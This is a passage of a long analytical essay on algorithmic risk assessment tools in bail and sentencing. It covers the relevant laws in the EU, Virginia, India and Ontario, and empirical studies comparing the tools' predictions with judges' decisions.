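Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions concern the judge's ability to disagree with the system, but they don't require her to show that she considered disagreeing. Article 86 does give the affected person a right to a clear explanation of the part the system played in the decision.

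Article 5 bans the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A program that picked out future offenders by their debts and neighborhoods would clearly be illegal. A bail score based on convictions and missed hearings is harder to classify. A court that wanted to keep the score could argue that convictions are verifiable facts about crime. But using a person's record to predict their behavior is close to what profiling means, and the exemption covers involvement in a crime, not the chance of a future one.

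The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Under the act as adopted, the high-risk duties apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest for the uses in Annex III.

In 2025, Virginia's House Bill 1642 added a section titled *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* to the state code. It covers decisions on pretrial detention or release, prosecution, sentencing, parole and several related matters. The judicial officer or other person in charge of the decision must make it, and nobody may make it "without the involvement of a human decision-maker." The use of a tool's recommendation or prediction is open to any challenge or objection that the law permits, which preserves existing rights to object but doesn't obviously create a new one.

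The definition of a tool covers any machine-based system or algorithm that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions, so the software that adds up PSA points would seem to qualify. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said he wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI tools, which often have biases and lack transparency, according to WVTF's public radio report *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

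An earlier version of the bill would have barred decisions made *solely* on the basis of a tool's recommendation. The governor returned the bill with changes, and the House accepted them 96 to 0. BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, still summarizes the law as a "sole basis" rule, but the statute doesn't contain those words. A sole-basis rule would require the judge to have at least one reason besides the recommendation. The rule that Virginia enacted requires her to be involved in the decision, which she is even if she only reads the recommendation, agrees with it and signs the order.

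The state's courts have taken the same position. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Rules for Generative AI Use* quote the statute, which took effect on July 1, 2025. *Authorized Use of Artificial Intelligence in Virginia's Judicial System* prohibits any AI system that makes a decision without a human decision-maker.

The Supreme Court of India's draft would require much more of the judge wherever it lets AI advise. Under the draft, no court may base an outcome solely on AI output. Sentencing requires a human in the loop, which the draft defines as mandatory human review, supervision and verification, with final authority and accountability resting with a person. The officer who uses AI carries all the blame for a bad decision. He can't excuse a plainly wrong or harmful order by saying that the system was opaque or that its output was fabricated. He must also take reasonable care to verify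 the output, although a loophole lets him skip verification if he records his reasons in writing.

The draft also forbids using AI to predict the outcome of disputes. That ban could cover a tool that proposes a sentence based on what judges did in similar cases, since such a proposal closely resembles a prediction. The court extended the deadline for comments to July 15, 2026, and in late November Jagran (2026), a Hindi news outlet, still described the rules as a draft.

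The judiciary of England and Wales has taken a similar position without a statute. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, senior judges say that AI may support the work of the courts but not replace judicial decision-making, according to the summary in Scottish Legal News' *England*.

### Guidance in the United States and Ontario

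The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organization, has also tried to set out what a court or agency should check before relying on such a tool. Its task force on AI first wrote a set of principles, then in March 2026 published a user decision framework that turns them into practical steps for agencies buying or deploying AI. The council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to police report writing, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and the classification of prisoners, but not to bail or sentencing.

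Still, the task force's approach is relevant to both. The task force declines to approve or reject a technology in general, because the same tool raises different problems depending on who uses it, for what purpose, on whom, and with what capacity for oversight. For the PSA, this would mean that a county with defense lawyers at every first hearing might reasonably use a recommendation that a county without them should not use.

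Ontario is unusual in writing rules for AI risk tools before they arrive. In *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, D’Andrea and Christian (2025) reported that Canadian criminal justice was not using these tools, but thought it was only a matter of time. Canadian courts do see older statistical tools, as *B.H.D.* shows. D’Andrea and Christian expected AI tools to face a "difficult legal gauntlet." They asked, among other things, whether a release matrix fits Canadian bail law and how a score would affect the judge's duty to give reasons.

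The Law Commission of Ontario finished its project in October 2026 with *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), after hearing from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The commission made 29 recommendations, which its *Project Overview* sorts into six groups, none specific to bail or sentencing. They include provincial legislation, a public registry of AI systems, standardized risk assessments, a dedicated supervisory body, and real access to justice for defendants in cases that involve AI.

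So (2026), in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*, adds that the commission wants mandatory public disclosure, continuous auditing, guarantees of judicial independence and a precautionary principle for AI systems. No Canadian government has yet passed a law on AI in the criminal courts. The Ontario Bar Association's submission went further on one point, calling algorithmic risk assessments incompatible with how Canadian law requires judges to sentence Indigenous and Black offenders. It still asked for human oversight wherever AI is used.

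### A rule that is easy to satisfy on paper

The main objection to the advisory position is that a judge can comply with a requirement to consider the recommendation without thinking about the case. A judge with forty cases on a Monday morning could write in each file that she has considered the assessment and all the circumstances. That statement would be equally true whether she weighed every case or glanced at each recommendation and signed.

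A rule that the recommendation must not be the sole basis for an order is especially easy to meet, because the judge can always cite another basis. If the tool recommends detaining Hale, the judge can cite his missed hearings and his open drug charge. Both are true, but the tool has already counted them, so the order would appear to rest on two grounds when it rested on one.

Supporters reply that even a minimal rule prevents a system from jailing people automatically and gives the defendant a particular person to argue with and appeal against. Higher courts can also require more than a stock phrase from the judge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing but limited its use. In *R v Natomagan* (2022), the Alberta Court of Appeal required that the methods and results of such tools be examined and understood by judges "rather than accepted without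 inquiry" (quoted by the Ontario Bar Association).

A stronger reply is that legislatures can require steps that leave evidence. They could require judges to record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, and to give reasons that would still support the order if every reference to the tool were deleted. They could also require courts to publish how often each judge follows the advice, and for which kinds of defendant. None of the laws described above requires any of this. India's draft requires judges to record why they did not check the AI's output, but not what they found when they did. Until a law requires such a record, the critics are right that nobody can tell whether a judge has complied or only appears to have.

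Even good records would leave some doubt about whether judges were deciding for themselves. A judge who follows the tool in 95 cases out of 100 may have stopped thinking, or the tool may have been right in all 95. Better evidence comes from what the judge does when the recommendation is wrong and something in the file or the hearing shows it.

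## The case for giving the tool more weight than the judge

A judge who can ignore a tool's recommendations will sometimes ignore a good one. Some scholars conclude that courts should presume the recommendation is correct, and that in easy cases the defendant needn't see a judge. Few of them want software to jail people without giving them a way to object. They mostly disagree about what a judge should have to do before departing from the tool's recommendation.

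### Why unequal judges matter

The argument starts from the principle that courts should treat similar defendants alike. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, calls unwanted variability in judgment "noise." A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Noise*, the book he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, gives the example of two felons who should each get five years. One gets three and the other gets seven, so both sentences are wrong even though the average is right.

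In the interview *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Sunstein (2023) traces noise to three sources. Some judges are stricter overall than others. Some are strict about one kind of case and lenient about another, while a colleague does the reverse. And the same judge may be harsher when she is tired. Hale, the invented defendant with an open drug charge and two missed hearings, could be released or jailed depending on whether his judge is stricter about drug charges or missed hearings.

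Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and one judge's decisions vary from day to day, according to the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan. Virginia has a tool that identifies low-risk offenders for sentences other than prison or jail. According to *Judging Risk*, a law review article, 42% of the offenders it rated low-risk in 2016 received such a sentence, but the rate varied extremely widely between judges. One judge likened using the tool's worksheets to going to psychics and gave them little attention.

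Sunstein thinks judges also make systematic mistakes. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture that draws on simulations by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, he describes "Current Offense Bias," in which judges treat high-risk people as safe when the new charge is minor and low-risk people as dangerous when it is serious. He also describes "Mugshot Bias," in which judges are more likely to release defendants who look well-groomed or have heavier faces, even after researchers account for race, skin color and demographics.

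A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. Anyone with access to it can rerun old cases, or change one fact and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a judge. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that removing noise prevents unequal treatment, though he grants that an algorithm can encode discrimination. Some noise also remains in the inputs, since one clerk may find a record of a missed hearing that another overlooks.

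The argument also needs the formula to decide at least as well as the judges it would constrain, because a consistent rule can still be arbitrary, such as one that jailed everyone born in March. Sunstein's claims on this point are fairly modest. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes him as saying that in the median study formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, and that the best tenth of bail judges beat the algorithm. But defendants don't get to pick their judge, and the blog's author would prefer an algorithm to decide a loved one's bail if the judge were unknown.

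If all this is right, a judge who departs from the formula should at least have to state a reason or get a second person to agree. Sunstein doesn't call for a binding rule for bail. He distinguishes algorithms that advise from algorithms that decide, calls the second kind more controversial, and would compare the harm from errors and the burden of making decisions under each. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, largely accepts his theory but warns that it can lead to misuse if people neglect the empirical and technical details.

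### Slobogin's presumption

Christopher Slobogin sets out a legal design for this, mainly in his book *Just Algorithms* (2021). His *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023) applies it to bail, using the PSA. The tool's result would be "presumptively dispositive," so barring unusual circumstances, a court could detain only people the tool rates high-risk. He expects that many fewer people would be jailed as a result. In a study of Cook County, Illinois, the PSA rated only 7% of arrestees high-risk for missing court and 8% for violent crime.

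Only extremely persuasive evidence could rebut the presumption. A judge could detain a low-scoring man who has threatened to kill his wife, or release a high-scoring man who missed earlier hearings when he had no job or car but now has both. Hale, with two scores of 5, would probably count as high-risk, so he would need extremely persuasive evidence to be released.

Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, adds a rule about which facts may count. Developers drop some factors they test because the data are hard to collect, and lawyers could still argue from those. They drop others because the factors don't predict anything. A judge who relied on these, or counted a defendant's record again after the tool had already counted it, would usually make the forecast worse.

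The presumption applies only if developers train the tool on local data and recheck it periodically, and if the tool is well calibrated as well as good at ranking people. These conditions could change the result for Hale. Slobogin suggests that prolonged detention should require a risk close to the certainty needed for an arrest, which judges in one survey put at about 45% on average. Hale's arrest score meets that standard on the original PSA figures but not on Montana's, where even the top score falls short. A Montana court that applied both the preconditions and Slobogin's standard might find that no arrest score justified detention.

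The half of the proposal that favors release is much easier to defend. Slobogin himself cites a New Mexico study with a false positive rate of 71% even if courts detained only people with a score of 6. His rule would also put the burden on Hale to rebut a forecast, whereas the federal law upheld in *Salerno* required prosecutors to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence.

For sentencing, Slobogin would base the range on what the offender deserves. A parole board would have to release the offender at the bottom of that range unless a risk assessment tool indicated a high risk of violent crime. Someone with a range of two to four years would normally leave prison after two. The judge would lose most of her say over the release date, but a high risk score could not keep this person in prison for more than four years.

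### Making overrides harder

Kentucky already lets a score settle some pretrial release decisions. Under the state's protocol (Kentucky Court of Justice, 2026), pretrial staff must decide whether a defendant qualifies for release, and they call a judge only if he doesn't. The protocol covers low- to moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors and certain low-level felonies, according to the court's *Pretrial Services* page. According to *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*, it was optional for judges from November 2015, became mandatory statewide in January 2017, and excludes, among others, anyone who has previously missed court or broken a release condition.

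Adams Attorneys' *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release*, a law firm's page on the original rules, gives the cut-off as 7 on a scale from 2 to 12. If that scale adds two PSA scores, as its range suggests, Hale has a 10. His missed hearings would exclude him anyway, so staff would phone a judge. The rule can be used to release people without a judge but not to jail anyone, and a wrong release usually involves someone accused of a minor offense.

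Kentucky has also tried a softer presumption, making release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. In effect, the default was only advice. Slobogin points out that judges faced no repercussions for overruling it, and that the state's supreme court had told them the guidelines did not limit their discretion.

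Requiring judges to give a reason when they override the tool would take them only seconds. *Judging Risk* suggests adding a drop-down menu to Virginia's sentencing software, with entries such as a belief that the offender's risk is higher than the score indicates, or the lack of a suitable local program. The data could show, for example, if judges are sending low-risk offenders to jail because the county has no drug treatment, in which case opening a clinic would help more than a stricter override rule.

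But judges can easily give reasons for overriding the tool. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and found that judges often departed from the PSA, although they gave reasons. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges had rejected as many as 66% of the release recommendations from pretrial staff. *Judging Risk* warns that individualized reasons would change nothing there if judges kept setting bail that poor defendants couldn't pay. The appeals court thought requiring written reasons would be too burdensome.

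A court could require a supervising judge to approve or refuse each decision to detain a defendant whom the tool would release. Suppose a court hears 200 cases a week, the tool recommends release in 150, and the first judge wants to detain 45 of those people. The supervisor would have 45 files to read while the defendants wait in jail. The rule would need a deadline, perhaps the next morning, after which any defendant whose detention she hasn't approved goes home. The rule would also slow down judges whose overrides are good, and a supervisor with the same habits as her colleagues would approve nearly every override.

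### Pittsburgh's judges

The most direct evidence for following the tool's recommendations more often comes from *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues. The data cover release hearings at Pittsburgh Municipal Court from 2017 through 2019, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*. The court assigned cases at random, so strict and lenient judges received similar defendants.

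When the tool recommended release, 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the grade of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often the judge followed the tool, but nothing the researchers observed about the judges explained half of the variation. There is no obvious legal reason why Hale's freedom should depend on his judge's previous occupation.

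Judges who followed the tool at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, yet the recidivism rate of the defendants assigned to each group did not differ. That comparison includes detained defendants, so it avoids the selective labels problem. Suppose two judges each receive 300 defendants, and one releases 70 while the other releases 220. If police later rearrest 60 of each judge's 300, the stricter judge has jailed 150 more people with no visible gain in safety. Racial disparities in detention also fell as judges followed the tool more often.

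Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the low-rate judges followed the recommendations more often, more people could go free with no effect on public safety. That is plausible, but random assignment only shows what happens to defendants who draw a judge who tends to agree with the tool, not what happens when a court forces a reluctant judge to comply. The judges who usually agreed may also have been better at choosing when to depart from the tool. These results also don't support binding recommendations to detain, since they concern judges who followed advice to release.

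*Effects of Pretrial Risk Assessments on Release Decisions and Misconduct Outcomes* (2021), an earlier evaluation, was a little less encouraging. When judges followed structured guidelines, defendants with risk assessments were released more often and spent less time in jail. But risk assessments were also associated with slightly higher rearrest rates, though not with more missed court dates. A court that binds its judges to release recommendations should probably expect many more releases and be prepared for a small rise in arrests.

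### What the formula leaves out

A formula predicts only the outcome its designers chose. New York City's release assessment, for instance, estimates whether someone will return to court. A judge may also consider whether the defendant is looking after a small child and how serious a new crime would be.

The case for Current Offense Bias is less secure than Sunstein suggests, because some of what looks like bias could be a judgment about harm. A judge who detains a low-risk man accused of a shooting may know that he is unlikely to be arrested again, but think a small chance of another shooting is worse than a large chance of shoplifting. The Pittsburgh judges who gave extra weight to the charge may have reasoned the same way, since equal recidivism rates don't by themselves rule out a difference in how serious the new crimes were.

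Supporters can reasonably defend a formula that ignores a judge's wish to teach a defendant a lesson at a bail hearing, because the law doesn't allow her to jail him before trial for that reason. This defense doesn't work for mercy, though. A judge can guard against flight and crime without jailing a high-scoring mother if she can find a safe way to send the mother home.

The case is harder to make for sentencing, where judges legitimately pursue several goals. Pruss (2021) argues that using algorithms to remove discretion and make sentences consistent presupposes that laws have one correct meaning that can be discovered mechanically. Many legal scholars reject that view. Slobogin's ranges answer part of the objection because people would still decide what a crime deserves, and his presumption allows exceptions. But any presumption strong enough to change many sentences will also suppress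 some reasonable disagreement between judges.

### Who sets the threshold

A binding recommendation moves the decision from the judge to whoever chose the cut-off. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 through 2023, and the assessment recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. If those recommendations had been binding, the people who chose the cut-off would have decided on release in nearly 222,000 cases before arraignment.

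The officials who drew the line may not have based it mainly on risk, either. Lowder and colleagues collected the decision tables of 29 Indiana counties that used the same tool. The tables differed in structure and in the options they offered, and they gave more weight to the charge than to the risk score. The score probably accounted for only 20% to 36% of the variation. A county that made such a table binding would mostly be enforcing its officials' views about charges, and Sunstein says judges give the charge too much weight. Evidence that the score predicts well would therefore be a poor reason to follow the table.

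Supporters reply that somebody always sets a threshold. Each judge now sets her own, thousands of times, usually without writing it down. Sunstein says in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that algorithms allow "new transparency about some difficult tradeoffs." *Judging Risk* argues that thresholds should be public choices, and compares them to bail schedules and sentencing guidelines. Virginia's legislature specified that the lowest-risk 25% of offenders should get alternative sentences. Voters can object to that figure, and legislators can change it with one vote.

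I find no way around the condition attached to this reply, which is that officials really do choose the threshold in public.

*Judging Risk* argues that officials have too often adopted risk tools without public discussion. A committee that fills in a table with no members of the public present is arguably less accountable than an elected judge who sits in open court.

Public thresholds are also easy to change in favor of more detention. After a released defendant kills someone, legislators could lower the threshold and jail thousands more people at once, while individual judges would react unevenly. Reformers who favor a binding rule because they expect it to reduce the jail population are assuming that legislators won't later lower the threshold.

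## Do the tools predict better than judges?

Making a tool's recommendation hard to override is sensible only if the tool predicts better than the judges it would constrain. The tools that courts use clearly predict better than guessing, but it is much less clear that they predict better than judges. The best-known evidence that algorithms predict better than judges comes from a simulation of an algorithm that no court has ever used.

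### How well the tools do alone

The tools' predictions are usually measured by AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2021 review by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS.

Results for sentencing tools were more mixed. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) looked for tests of 11 tools and found 36 studies covering nearly 600,000 people. It relied mainly on the 16 studies that had more than 500 subjects and no author who had developed the tool, because small studies and developers' own studies tended to report better results. AUCs in those 16 studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The PCRA, a tool for people under federal supervision, performed best, with a combined AUC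 of 0.73. No other tool had a combined AUC above 0.66.

Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 studies to be at high risk of bias. They found no eligible test of Virginia's sentencing tool, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, and only its developers had tested Britain's OASys. Only two of the 36 studies checked calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual offenses. In one, the tool predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 30% too many, though that gap could have been due to chance.

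Newer tests look similar. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71 for a tool called OxRec. In *How well does CJA's pretrial release assessment work?* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025), New York City's Criminal Justice Agency reviewed its eight-factor release assessment after more than five years of use. An earlier check by two economists who helped build the assessment found it well calibrated across racial groups (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*).

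Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, points out that even a tool that has tested well can become less accurate when the local population, the crime rate or police practices change, and he wants independent bodies to audit every tool periodically. He adds that very few risk assessment techniques do better than 0.75.

A tool with an AUC of 0.7 is more useful to a county than to a judge deciding one case. Suppose such a tool scores 1,000 released people, and police later rearrest 300 of them. If the scores of people who are rearrested and people who aren't follow bell curves of the same width, about 107 of the 200 people with the highest scores will be rearrested, compared with about 24 of the 200 with the lowest. A county could use these scores to decide where to spend its supervision budget, but a judge who jailed everyone in the top group would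 jail about 93 people, nearly half the group, who would not have been rearrested.

### What an arrest measures

All these figures depend on what counts as reoffending, and most studies count new arrests or convictions. Police never hear about many crimes, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. Suppose two men each shoplift five times in a year. Police patrol one man's neighborhood every day and arrest him twice, but they never catch the other. A tool that gave the first man a high score and the second a low one would look accurate about both, although the two men behaved identically.

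Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust tests that use missed court dates more, because missed court dates depend less on how many officers a city employs. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that developers concerned about bias use convictions, or arrests for serious offenses, where officers have less discretion. But serious offenses are rarer, so a test needs many more people to produce reliable results.

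The outcome a tool predicts also has to match the legal question. Slobogin notes that many instruments estimate risk over several years, which is no use to a judge who needs to know the risk over the few months before trial. Some count simple assaults as violence when the statute is meant for much more serious acts.

Flawed arrest data may bias a comparison in the tool's favor. Developers train the tool to predict arrests, whereas a judge may be trying to predict crime. If she correctly predicts that a man will steal but he is never caught, researchers will score her prediction as wrong.

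### Why judges are hard to grade

Judges rarely write down a prediction. They release people or jail them, and researchers have to work backward from that.

The first difficulty is that nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Researchers can't assume that a jailed man would have behaved like a released man with the same record, because the judge saw more than the record. If two men have identical files but one mutters threats at his ex-wife during the hearing, the judge may jail him and release the other. An algorithm that treated the two as equally risky would make the detention look needless.

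Judges also have legitimate aims besides prediction. A judge who gives a low-risk embezzler four years may think he deserves it. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the error researchers make when they conclude that an algorithm decides better because it does better on one goal, while ignoring the judge's other goals. The problem is smaller at bail hearings, which is one reason so much of this research concerns bail.

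Asking judges for their predictions avoids part of this problem. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that these predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the defendants had done over the next 20 years. That corresponds very roughly to an AUC of 0.6, near the bottom of the range for the tools. But developers test the tools over months or a few years, and nobody knows how well the PSA would predict over 20 years.

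### Lay people against COMPAS

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared the risk assessment tool COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offenses, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Since 48% of the defendants had been rearrested, someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time.

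Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and aren't used in the risk score. The correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why untrained people were nearly as accurate as COMPAS.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw only a few facts, all of them good predictors, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Judges get long files and may never find out what happened. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, varying whether participants got feedback and how many facts they saw.

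When the researchers repeated the study under its original conditions, they got almost the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and the researchers' own simple statistical model 68%. Without feedback, participants were still right 62% of the time.

The gap opened up when the outcome was rare. Police had arrested only 11% of the same Florida defendants for a violent crime. Here COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%. The researchers had told everyone the true rate, repeatedly, and people still guessed too high. (Predicting no violence from anyone would have matched the 89%.)

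Extra information improved the algorithms' predictions but did very little for people's. Lin and colleagues added ten facts about matters such as work, education and drug use to records from another tool, the LSI-R. Participants then rated a group of probationers, and the half they rated riskiest included 58% of those who were later incarcerated again, compared with about 50% for a half chosen at random. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own model. When participants and tools both had only a few facts, participants generally ranked people about as well as the tools did.

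Slobogin takes these results as a sign that judges, who get little feedback and a lot of distracting information, probably do worse alone than with a valid tool. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it. The participants were not judges, and every added fact was relevant to reoffending, so nobody had to ignore an emotional plea or an angry prosecutor. The gap might be wider in real courtrooms, or it might be narrower because judges hear things that appear in no file. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed the new results, but that current analyses agree that neither people nor algorithms are close to perfect.

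Feedback made participants less prone to overestimate risk, which could be useful to courts whatever they think of algorithms. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts have judges record their estimates and then show them how often the people they considered high-risk reoffended, but are less hopeful that this would help judges tell riskier defendants from safer ones.

### Kleinberg's simulation in New York

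*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) did more than any other study to persuade people that algorithms could beat real judges. It is also the source of Sunstein's claims about judges who give too much weight to the current charge. The study used bail decisions from New York City, where state law directed judges to focus on whether a defendant would return to court, so the problem of omitted aims was fairly small.

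Researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants, whose behavior the courts had recorded. It combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. They then compared its predictions with judges' decisions and found that judges had released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk.

To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The most lenient fifth of judges saw similar defendants to the strictest fifth but released them at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher.

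Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 85. The strict judge releases 65, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 85 and use the algorithm to choose the 20 riskiest for jail. That leaves 65, the same number the strict judge released. The lenient judge released all of those 65, so the records show how many missed court. If 11 did, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge, and the researchers didn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done.

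This test compares a strict judge with a lenient judge plus an algorithm, so the algorithm has some human help. The lenient judge had already met all 100 defendants and jailed the 15 who worried her most, perhaps for reasons that aren't in any database.

The strict judges did poorly at choosing which additional people to jail. Those people came from all along the risk scale, but most would have come from the top if the judges had been good at spotting risk.

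The researchers then simulated a city in which the algorithm made every decision. They had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, so they tried several. In the simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

"Crime" in these figures, including the 24.7%, mainly means missed court dates. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) also checked other outcomes, in case judges had been pursuing them. In the working-paper version, they reported reductions in every category of crime, including violence, and similar results in a national dataset.

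The researchers also built a model that predicted what judges would decide, without considering what defendants would do. Following this model would have reduced crime more than following the judges. Such a model keeps a judge's general habits but drops her variations from case to case. If those variations had mostly reflected good private information, dropping them should have made the decisions worse. The researchers concluded that judges were mistaking noise for useful information.

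No court ever used this algorithm. In November 2019, New York introduced a different tool, which Ludwig and Mullainathan, both members of Kleinberg's team, helped design. It adds up weighted factors so that people can understand it. The simulated gains don't apply to the New York assessment, let alone the PSA. They also depend on judges following every recommendation, which judges have never done.

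### Judges one at a time

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the city's judges, which assumed that they all had roughly the same aims and equally good private information. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) used the same New York data but examined each judge separately, allowing aims and private information to differ between judges. He asked whether any combination of the two could explain each judge's decisions.

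Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 45% of whom miss court, and jails another. Outcomes for similar defendants released by more lenient judges suggest that at most 30% of the jailed group would have missed court. If she cares about missed court dates and has no other reason to treat the groups differently, she has misjudged which group is riskier, and nothing she privately knew about the defendants could justify her decisions.

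Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this sort. The true share could be higher, because the other judges may have erred in ways the test can't detect. The test also needs an assumption about which facts may matter to a judge for their own sake. If every fact in the file may matter to her in that way, any pattern of decisions could be rational, and no data could show a mistake.

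In an earlier draft, Rambachan (2022) traced the mistakes to both ends of the risk scale, where judges didn't distinguish enough between predictably safe and predictably risky people. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases at those two ends did at least as well as the judges and sometimes considerably better. Letting it decide every case could improve on the judges or do up to 25% worse on a cautious, worst-case measure, depending on how one weighed missed hearings against time in jail.

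I think this is a better guide to policy than Kleinberg's headline figures because it identifies the cases in which a court would gain from trusting the algorithm.

### Do judges already follow simple rules?

Defenders of judges say that judges notice things a formula can't. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well simple formulas could reproduce judges' decisions in more than 22,000 bail hearings before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they looked for a short series of yes-or-no questions, on matters such as age or earlier warrants, that would reproduce the decisions about whether to release someone without a cash payment.

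For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such rules matched at least 85% of decisions. But the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that fit none of the good rules they had found for the magistrate involved, which was bound to improve the match. Magistrates also refused release without payment in 82.5% of all the cases, so always predicting refusal would have been right most of the time.

Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and traced every one to a form error, a record from outside the county, or a detail missing from the database. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him.

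So the magistrates did use private information, but in perhaps a fifth of cases at most. In the rest, they seem to have worked from the same sort of facts as a risk tool, though each had a different rule. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate repeated her own earlier decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, so they can't all have had the best rule. The study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether any magistrate predicted better than a tool, or whether the man who had been in custody elsewhere came back to court.

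### What would settle it

The evidence indicates that the tools courts now use sort people by risk better than chance, and probably better than most people would after reading the same full file. Nobody has shown that they generally predict better than judges who also hold a hearing. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who are optimistic about algorithms, concede that some tools in use were no more accurate than the judges they were supposed to correct. One comparison based on a randomized trial favored judges over the PSA.

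The case for better tools is stronger. Kleinberg and Rambachan both found avoidable mistakes in New York, and a well-built algorithm could prevent some of them. But both used the same data, from one city between 2008 and 2013. A more complicated method also doesn't guarantee a better tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence as mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods.

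A court could run a more decisive test without jailing anyone by lottery. After each bail hearing, the judge would write down her decision and her estimate of the risk before seeing any score. The tool would score the same defendant, with its cut-off set so that it would detain as many people as she would. Only the cases where they disagree would matter. The court would release everyone whom only the tool would detain, and a random half of those whom only the judge would detain, then record who missed court. If 35% of the first group missed court and 20% of those released from the second did, the tool would have predicted missed court dates better than the judge.

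Violence would be much harder to study. Distinguishing a 3% rate of arrest for violent crime from a 4% rate would take more than 5,000 people in each group, and few counties have that many disagreements in a year. Judges would also have to agree to release, at random, people they had just decided to jail. Courts could exclude defendants accused of the most serious crimes, but then the study would not cover the cases that worry judges most.

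## What recommendations changed in bail courts

A tool that predicts better than a judge improves outcomes only if the judge decides differently after seeing it and the new decisions lead to fewer crimes, fewer missed hearings or fewer days in jail. Researchers have run randomized trials of the PSA in Wisconsin and Utah to test this. In both places, judges' decisions moved a little closer to the recommendations, but there is no clear sign that defendants behaved differently afterward.

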